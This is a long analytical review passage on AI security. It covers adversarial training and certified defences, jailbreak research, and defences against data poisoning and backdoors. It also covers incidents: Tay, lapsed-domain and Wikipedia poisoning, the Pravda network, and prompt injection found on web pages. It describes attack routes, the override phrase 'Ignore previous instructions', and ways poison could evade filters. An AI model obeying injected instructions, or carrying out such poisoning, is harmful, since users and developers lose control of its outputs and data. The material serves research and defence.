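Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and J the network's error. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the error, and the developer chooses the network's weights to minimise that maximum. Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical, so the developer approximates it with a series of gradient steps that raise the error, bringing δ back within the limit after each one. She then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly.

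Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of each training step at about nine times the ordinary cost when the attack takes the usual ten steps. Their best network leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as it stood in April 2026:

| Network | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
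| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The second-placed network scores 75.28% against the standard attacks, which would put it first, but only 73.10% against an attack suited to its design. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to contribute adaptive attacks so that developers do not simply tune their defences to the standard ones. The leaderboard has no entry later than 2024, so it gives little idea of whether anyone could now do better.

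The gain of nearly 30 points since 2018 required a lot of data and computation. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. Extra images probably help partly because adversarially trained networks overfit easily. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical run in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues.

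More computation alone is unlikely to make networks fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Limiting changes to eight brightness steps is therefore a less reliable way to keep the original label correct than it seems. The study used images from attacks on the most robust network, which may rely more on features that people can see, so fooling it may require altering those features.

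Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, networks designed to resist pixel changes within the usual limit were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For a network that would otherwise be right 96% of the time, this roughly triples the number of mistakes. The average drop was 8.52 points on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

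About half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. If only exact matches are counted, the accuracy loss falls to 13.96 points on CIFAR-100 but rises slightly to 7.92 on CIFAR-10. The averages also include many older networks. The current leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, though it is larger and was trained on far more images.

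### Certified robustness

Adversarial training cannot rule out that a stronger attack will succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the output. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give such a proof for a method that works with any classifier. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

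If the most common label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change shorter than R in straight-line distance can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only a little, however badly the network behaves.

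Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 920 of 1,000 noisy copies "dog". The true probability is then at least about 0.90, with 99% confidence, so every other label has at most 0.10. Φ⁻¹ of these values is 1.28 and −1.28, which gives

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

An attacker could cover that distance by changing 1,000 pixel values by about five brightness steps each. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the usual eight steps covers a distance of 1.74, well outside the guarantee. Even if the network classified all 1,000 copies as "dog", R would reach only about 1.3, because 1,000 votes cannot rule out occasional disagreement.

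The guarantee takes a lot of computation, since the network has to run 1,000 times for one decision. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy, because it hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ at 0.25 was right on 67% of untouched images, and they could certify the correct label for 49% against any change shorter than 0.5. To certify labels against changes up to 3.0, they needed σ at 1.0, which lowered accuracy on untouched images to 44%. They could certify only 12% of images against changes of that size.

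### What text lacks

Adversarial training and smoothing both depend on a way to compare inputs and a way to compare outputs. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the most an attacker can achieve on an input x as

max over x̃ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x̃) )

The largest change an attacker can cause in a model's output is the maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x), where f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d is the distance between two outputs. An attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a certificate gives an upper bound. For an image classifier, C(x) contains the images within ε of x, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not.

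Text has no equally useful distance between inputs, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed, and many jailbreaks are not small changes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out a further problem with smoothing, which is that the usual random noise is not defined for discrete tokens.

A developer can instead change random characters in several copies of a prompt and follow the majority of the replies. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count random preprocessing among the improvised defences whose security nobody can properly quantify.

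They also argue that a limit on the input makes little sense for jailbreaks. Image researchers need one because replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. But a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb whatever the request looks like, so C(x) should include every possible text.

The output is as much of a problem. For a photograph of a dog, every label except "dog" is wrong, so the attacker and the developer both know what error to calculate. A request to a chatbot has many acceptable replies, and people disagree about which of the rest are harmful. Developers therefore train against something they can calculate, such as the probability that a reply begins by agreeing to a harmful request, or against attacks that have already worked. This may help a good deal, but it no longer approximates the worst case, as the inner maximum in adversarial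 training is meant to.

The older checks for flawed tests also do not work well for language models. Schwinn and colleagues note that automatic attacks on these models often fail even with no limit on the input, and that people still find better attacks by hand.

### The dispute over progress

Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers now study problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones, and that another decade of work may produce little. They point out that the field has still not solved the much simpler problem of small changes to images. They also give reasons to distrust reported successes. If a defence filters a chatbot's replies with a model similar to the one that judges the test, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing harmful replies that the judge also misses. Companies also update commercial models without saying so, which makes tests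 hard to repeat.

Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis but are more hopeful about a remedy. They want researchers to break the problem into measurable parts, use open models and shared leaderboards, and test each type of harm separately. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The overall score then combines weakness under attack with developers' choices about training.

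Schwinn and colleagues describe the two papers as complementary. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems for work that aims at scientific understanding, though they accept looser demonstrations where the danger is clear and immediate. The two groups differ mainly in what they expect. Schwinn and colleagues see an opportunity to avoid past mistakes, whereas Rando and colleagues warn that even the well-defined problems may stay unsolved.

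The record on images partly supports both. A precise problem let researchers expose bad defences quickly and measure the rise from 44% to 74%. However, it did not make image classifiers secure, and small pixel changes were always a simplified version of what real attackers might do. A language problem could be just as precise. For example, researchers might let an attacker add 20 tokens to a request and count only one exact reply as success. A good result would be progress on that problem, but researchers would learn little from it about persuasive jailbreaks or prompt injection.

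The 2026 version of Rando and colleagues' paper also answers several objections. One objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not identify anything correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved.

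The prompt injection competition fits that distinction, since success rates were as low as 0.5% per attempt but no model resisted every attack. Still, the average seems more valuable than Rando and colleagues allow. An attacker who succeeds 0.5% of the time needs about 17 times as many attempts as one who succeeds 8.5% of the time, which matters if each attempt costs money or risks discovery. It matters less if the attacker can practise on her own copy of the system and send only the attack that works.

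### Keeping poison out

Defences against poisoning can act on the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. Rando and colleagues point out that testing them properly requires a clean model for comparison, and a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Nasr and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences against poisoning and backdoors too.

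Filtering removes suspicious documents before training. The published results are discouraging, although they come from older systems. The quality filter that Xu and colleagues tested hardly distinguished poisoned translations from the originals. Schuster and colleagues got a better result on one attack, but with false alarms on most clean files.

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Suppose a training set of 260 billion tokens consists of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It would discard 2.6 million clean documents to remove about 247 poisoned ones. Losing 1% of the data should do little harm unless the filter mostly removes one kind of text, such as computer code. False alarms do much more harm in a defence that checks every input once the model is in use, because each one can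 spoil an answer that would have been correct.

The more serious problem is that the 99% figure depends on the attacker ignoring the filter. An attacker who can guess how the filter works can run her documents through a similar one and publish only those that pass. The smuggling attack on translation used a similar method, keeping only sentences that a public translator handled in the desired way.

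Provenance checks examine where each document came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A developer can store a short digital fingerprint of a trusted page and reject a later copy that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who tampers with a page after someone has approved it, but not one who publishes poison on her own website, because that document is exactly what its owner wrote. If a developer discovers one poisoned page, provenance records would still help find others from the same source.

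Continued training on clean data does not require a list of suspects. It suppressed the backdoor made by Sanderson and colleagues, but not the one made by Hu and colleagues. An adaptive attacker would choose behaviour that ordinary post-training does not counteract. The developer also cannot easily tell whether the extra training worked, because she does not know which trigger to test.

Trigger reconstruction is meant to solve that problem. For an image classifier, the defender takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to almost any image. In a network with the stop-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues, a small square should be enough to produce the "speed limit" label, while the other labels should require much larger patterns. The method assumes a short list of labels and a small trigger that works on almost any input.

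Neither assumption holds in general for language generators. The defender does not know which output to search for, although she can guess at likely ones, such as a command that downloads a program. A scan can also raise false alarms. Wallace and colleagues found strings that made an unpoisoned GPT-2 write racist text, so finding such a string does not show that someone planted it. A failed search does not show that a model is clean either, because Carlini and colleagues' text attacks found few of the known solutions. Sun and colleagues' backward-probability test avoids this search by checking each input as it arrives, but it needs a reverse model trained on clean data.

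Certified partitioning offers a proof instead. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each document must be assigned to a part based only on its own content, so that adding one document does not move the others. Suppose 100 spam filters vote 70 to 30 that a message is spam. A poisoned email can corrupt only the filter that trained on it, and switching that filter's vote narrows the gap by two. Nineteen poisoned emails therefore cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

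The guarantee becomes very hard to achieve for large language models. Protection against 250 poisoned documents requires a gap of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 models. If they shared 260 billion tokens, each would train on about half a billion, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' main experiment was trained on. The models could vote on each next token, but good models often choose different tokens because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. The gap would then be small even without an attack, and the certificate would guarantee little protection.

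### Limiting what a deceived model can do

All these defences are meant to make the model itself behave correctly. Developers can also assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and limit the damage. For example, an email assistant might read messages and write drafts, while a separate program asks the user before sending anything. An injected instruction may cause the model to try to leak a document, but it cannot affect that program. The developer can also test this safeguard like ordinary software, by checking that the assistant has no other way to send mail.

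Such limits work regardless of the cause of the failure. If an agent may download programs only from an approved list of sites, the rule should stop the command from Hu and colleagues' experiment whether it came from a backdoor or a hidden instruction in a web page. The rule fails if the attacker can place her program on an approved site.

A stronger defence separates trusted from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and plans what to do. A second model reads the untrusted text, such as an email, but has no tools and can return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a date. An attacker can still cause it to return a false date, but cannot pass a hidden instruction through a field that accepts only dates. This partly restores the boundary between instructions and data that ordinary language generators lack.

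Permissions do not prevent harm that an agent can do within them. In the competition scenario with the contract deadline, the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message as read and leave it out of a summary. An email assistant needs to be able to do both. For the same reason, a developer should not estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the failure rates of the two approaches. If a model obeys 1% of injected instructions and permissions block 90% of harmful actions, the remaining risk is 0.1% only if the attacker chooses harmful actions at random, and she will prefer those that the permissions allow.

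Both approaches also make models less useful. Researchers can measure this loss for hardening. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues tested lowered a chatbot's usefulness by only about two points, much less than the average loss from adversarial training in image classifiers, though the two scales are not comparable.

How much restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness depends mostly on the work it has to do. An agent that never takes instructions from emails can't carry out the request "do what my accountant asks in her last message". If 5% of tasks are like this, the rule lowers task success by about five percentage points, but if 40% are, it makes the agent much less useful. An agent that asks for approval each time can complete more of these tasks, but users who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

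Rando and colleagues note that some simulated environments precisely measure both the attacker's success and the agent's usefulness. But adding tasks to them takes a lot of work, so the measured loss of usefulness from a defence may reflect the chosen tasks more than the agent's future work.

They also worry that developers increasingly rely on complicated, secret layers of protection. They accept that these layers protect users, but warn that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them properly. This objection is stronger for hidden filters than for permissions, because a rule that an agent cannot send mail without approval works equally well if the attacker knows about it.

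Permissions are most useful for agents, because the developer can restrict their actions. They do little against a translator that turns "help refugees" into "stop refugees" or a summariser that flatters one politician, because the harm is in the text. For those systems, developers have to protect the training data, harden the model or check its output.

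## Observations of deployed systems and reported incidents

Reports from deployed systems can show how often people attack those systems, which experiments can't. But outsiders see what a chatbot wrote and rarely see why. The same false answer could come from poisoned training data, a bad web page or an ordinary mistake.

### Tay

Sun and colleagues illustrated the danger of backdoors with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. In less than a day, it was endorsing Hitler and writing that it hated Jews and feminists, as CNN (2016) reported. Some users had found that Tay would post whatever they said after telling it to "repeat after me". Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Tay had posted about 100 tweets a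 minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

The "repeat after me" trick was a very simple crafted input that let anyone make Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeat offensive words from their own message. It required no backdoor or other tampering with Tay's training. Tay also picked up new language from its conversations, so it may have learned some of the abuse from users, which would count as data poisoning. Microsoft caught the problem quickly because Tay was offensive in public, whereas a backdoored chatbot behaves normally until it receives its trigger.

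Tay is good evidence for premise 3 because the bad text reached the public directly. It also shows that strangers will attack a chatbot for fun. It provides almost no evidence of how easily someone could plant a hidden trigger in a text generator.

### Getting poison into web data

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set.

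Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone who buys such a domain controls what later developers download from it. LAION-400M contains about 408 million captioned images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of them, or roughly 41,000 images.

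The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten collections to see whether anyone still downloaded them. They returned an error to every request and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a network that matches images with captions. The network gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. A similar attack made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time. Both results concern classification, so they don't show that 1,000 poisoned items would substantially affect a language generator.

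The second attack uses Wikipedia and matters more for text. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Developers normally use periodic copies instead of the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes keeps the vandalised text permanently. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time edits to precede it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have entered the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

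They made no edits themselves, and their estimate ignores the blocks and editing limits that Wikipedia would impose. They say poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen, but an attacker would need far less. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 6.5% is several hundred thousand, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains this way, by searching two collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, which belonged to a speculator who showed every visitor an advertisement. This is mildly reassuring about those two collections, but the search could only have detected one kind of attack.

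### What dataset builders have changed

Six of the ten collections now publish a digital fingerprint of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added a fingerprint-checking option to the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three large collections released in 2023, after the researchers' warning first circulated, still lacked fingerprints.

The check also discards a lot of usable data. The researchers compared images they had downloaded in 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched exactly. A strict check would discard the other 62%, even though site owners often change images for harmless reasons such as resizing. Developers who want as much data as possible therefore have a reason to leave the check off.

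For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding each copy back while volunteers review recent edits. They estimated that volunteers undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. The Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to undo malicious changes.

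### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots through the web comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It mostly republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and by one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few readers (one of the main English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month), which is a fair reason to suspect that the operators are writing for machines.

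NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gave the first widely cited figures. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

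Only 56 responses linked to a false story on a Pravda site, and some of those debunked the story. So at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link, partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. Because the network reprints other people's claims, a false answer without a link could have come from the Russian state broadcaster RT or a social media post. The chatbot might also have accepted a false premise in the question. The 33% figure therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had also published, but it does not show that the network caused the answers.

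Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected to the audit on other grounds. NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, some prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and answers that flagged a claim as disputed could count as repeating it. They ran their own test in April 2025 with 13 prompts, including five of NewsGuard's. They put each prompt to four chatbots four times from each of two countries, for 416 responses in total. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 (8%), and only four of these used the link to support a false claim.

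These figures are less precise than the total of 416 responses suggests. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again, so the repeats added little information beyond the 52 combinations of prompt and chatbot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent chatbot, produced about 14 of the 21 false answers. A different choice of prompts or chatbots could easily have changed the 5% rate of false answers.

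The two studies also disagree about why chatbots cite Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They point out that the links came almost entirely from prompts about very specific claims that mainstream media had not covered. If the network had successfully "groomed" the chatbots, they argue, links should have appeared for all sorts of prompts.

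Data voids don't rule out manipulation, because an attacker can deliberately exploit one by flooding an uncovered topic with false articles. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void deliberately. Their evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the network has had little effect on questions that reliable sources answer well.

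Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each claim. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

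| Test | Chatbots | Responses | Repeated or supported the claim | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 10 | 450 | 33.55% | 48.22% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% | – |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | – | about 75% |

The rise from 48% to 75% may partly reflect better chatbots, but the two figures don't form a trend because the tests differed. NPR left out the prompts that deliberately sought misinformation, a third of NewsGuard's total, and used newer claims from three countries.

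Unlike the earlier tests, NPR's also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. For a user choosing between a chatbot and a page of links, this comparison matters more than the chatbot's error rate alone.

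Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is probably true, and the same criticism applies to the other two tests. All three measure how chatbots answer questions researchers chose, and provide little evidence of how many people ask such questions and believe the answers. AI companies could publish totals from their own records, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest, without revealing individual conversations.

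### Search results or training data

If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a Pravda page it found through live search, its developer can block the site the same day, but a false claim learned in training stays in the model's weights until further training changes it.

Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot found an article by search or learned it in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and the audit appeared in early March. Training and releasing a model takes far longer than the time between those dates, so the chatbot must have found the article by search.

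Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who ran a similar test. He posted an invented article on his own website, ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the paper's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through web search rather than training, so the test shows how easily one page can mislead a chatbot that searches the web.

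Where dates don't help, a tester can switch off web search to see whether an answer came from training. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) did this with four models and 2,267 Canadian news stories, and found that the models could still supply a lot of information about the news, which they must have learned in training. False answers are harder to interpret than correct ones, because a model asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" may accept the premise even if the story wasn't in its training data. A good test would include similar claims that nobody had published. If the model accepted those just as often, there would be no reason to attribute its false answers to poisoned data.

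A third method is to give a model the opening of an article and see whether it can continue the text word for word. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, used this method on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training. DFRLab first searched Common Crawl and found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in its archive had grown from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release of about 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

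Whether any model has learned from them is still unknown. Llama's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested older propaganda instead:

- The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from its main site.
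- It could not reproduce articles from a Chinese operation either. That operation's websites load their text with scripts that Common Crawl does not run, so the archive had saved empty pages.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The RT result does show that a propaganda article was in the training data of a major model, but a model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily present its claims as true. The training data may also have included many articles debunking the same claims, and the model might well debunk them when a user asks. To show that the article did harm, someone would have to compare the model's answers with those of a similar model trained without it.

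DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to compromise a model, but unlike a rare trigger, most claims about Ukraine are contradicted by a large amount of other text. The 40,000 pages could have more effect on obscure topics and in languages with less training data, where DFRLab also expects the worst results.

States can influence training data openly. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders. The models answered more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute it to government control over what gets published in those languages. Such control has probably influenced models more than any backdoor so far, though it falls outside most definitions of an attack.

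### Campaigns to poison AI models

Poison Fountain is a public campaign to corrupt AI training data. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned material. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* attributes the campaign to a group of industry insiders, and its anonymous source works for a large US technology company. According to Red Hot Cyber, the organisers think regulation will fail because the technology has already spread too widely and AI companies lobby against rules.

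The Register reports that the October 2025 work on 250 poisoned documents inspired the campaign. If so, the campaign's organisers may have misread the result. Those documents planted a backdoor, but a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions would probably not make a model worse at everything.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that commercial models are hard to poison because AI companies filter and review their data. It describes specialised systems in hospitals and banks as easier targets, since they often use narrower datasets and fewer checks. None of these reports identifies a commercial model that a campaign has damaged. They do show that people want to poison models and are distributing material for it. Nobody had evidence of this when Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks in 2022 and 2023.

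### Prompt injection and memory poisoning in use

There is much better evidence that people are trying prompt injection, because the hidden instructions must be placed where an AI system can read them, and researchers can often read them too. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a repository that collects 2–3 billion web pages a month, and the security company Forcepoint separately searched public websites. Both found instructions aimed at AI agents.

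Most of the prompt injections Google found on web pages were crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as attributing them mainly to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Others were meant to improve a site's ranking or steal data. daily.dev, summarising the same research, says that detections of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the number of detections, it's hard to tell whether this means a few more pages or thousands more.

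These searches probably miss the more skilful attacks. Forcepoint searched for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", but the most widely reused attack in the prompt injection competition was written as a simulation with a control panel and does not need to contain such a phrase. Phrase searches can also raise false alarms. For example, they could flag an article about these attacks by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The article opens with a notice, apparently meant for AI tools, telling the reader not to follow the commands below.

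The same article reports the first case Unit 42 had observed of a web page using hidden instructions to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unlike the pranksters, this attacker had a clear financial motive. An instruction found on a live page confirms only that someone attempted an attack, and investigators who want to confirm that it worked need records from the system that read the page, which normally only its operator has.

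ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, collected examples of researchers using prompt injection to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to take control of a smart home system. Because the weaknesses were in real products, these demonstrations are stronger evidence than tests on a laboratory model, but they don't show whether any criminal has done the same.

Some assistants save facts and instructions between conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false item into that memory, which can influence the assistant weeks later. Like a backdoor, the item can lie dormant, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and an operator can remove it by deleting it from memory. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers don't yet use the technique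 widely and that most examples come from researchers. He recommends recording where each memory came from, letting unverified ones expire, and having a person approve payments and other irreversible actions.

### What real attackers do

Much of the research may be a poor guide to the danger if real attackers rarely use the methods that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues argued this in their 2022 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group worked with people from industry and could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack.

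*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses systems that watch a computer network for intruders. Attackers don't have the weights of such a system, and its owners don't let strangers send it test inputs. The measurements it uses also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one without affecting the rest. According to the paper, the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

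One reply to the sceptics is that an attacker doesn't need gradients and can instead try random changes and keep the best one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker, who otherwise follows the same strategy as a gradient-based attack. The attacker must still be able to measure which change works best, so this answers the sceptics only where attackers can test their inputs on the target or a copy of it.

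The sceptics seem to be right about the method of attack on language generators. The users who attacked Tay computed nothing, and as far as anyone can tell, neither did the people who put instructions on the web pages that Google found. Both groups wrote ordinary sentences. An attacker has no reason to learn optimisation if a well-phrased request is enough. This weakens the argument from adversarial images to language generators, since the attacks that people use on generators owe so little to the work on images, but developers still need to secure generators about as much as before.

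Figures on how often attacks happen would be more useful than examples, but they are scarce. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* states that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a rate for data poisoning. Vectra sells security products, so it has no obvious motive to play the problem down. The page still calls the threat "no longer theoretical" and cites two examples. The first is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in a popular model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The second is the experiment by Alber and colleagues with medical misinformation. Neither is a case of someone poisoning another developer's training data. Malware in a repository can infect the computer of whoever downloads it without changing how a model behaves, and Alber and colleagues poisoned their own models.

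### The missing pretraining backdoor

Neither the search by Carlini and colleagues nor any of the later audits and reports identifies a malicious backdoor that someone planted in a widely deployed model through its pretraining data. How reassuring this is depends on how likely people would be to find such a backdoor if it existed. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one exists, and d the probability that a report would have confirmed it by now. If there are no false reports, the probability after hearing of none is

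p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the prior probability of a backdoor, p, is 10%. If investigators would have had a 90% chance of finding the backdoor, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, the probability falls to about 9.5%.

For pretraining backdoors, d is probably small, because standard tests don't reveal them and most developers keep their training data secret. A company that discovered a backdoor might fix it without reporting it, and an attacker might wait years before using one.

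To confirm that a model's strange behaviour came from a poisoning attack, investigators would also need to find the poisoned documents in the training data, show that they caused the behaviour, and have some evidence that their author intended it.

The absence of reports is better evidence that attacks are rare when those attacks would leave visible traces. Researchers can scan billions of web pages for hidden instructions, and users can see the link when a chatbot cites a Pravda article. If skilled prompt injections were common on public websites, someone would probably have found a good number of them, though an attack sent by private email would be much harder to see.

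### Official guidance

Government bodies have acted without waiting for confirmed cases. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in the US and abroad published guidance on protecting the data used by AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance treats data as part of the supply chain throughout a system's life. It recommends checking the source of data at collection and testing their quality. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "secure-by-design" systems in national security and for agencies to share information about threats to AI.

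This is a reasonable response to evidence that an attack is feasible. Buying a lapsed domain costs little and could go unnoticed for years, so an agency that waited for a public incident might act too late. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also doesn't rely on incident figures. It classifies attacks by the attacker's aims and by what the attacker must control, so a developer can see which attacks could apply to a given system.

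Guidance based on experiments can go wrong when those experiments are reported inaccurately. ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", but the largest model in the underlying study had 13 billion weights. An official who took the claim literally might spend too much on keeping out small numbers of documents and too little on securing live search, the only place where the Pravda network has had confirmed effects.

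The recommended checks on where data come from would also do little against the Pravda network, which publishes under its own names and, as NewsGuard points out, keeps adding new ones. Blocking its known sites would not remove the claims it spreads either, because the network copied them from other sites.
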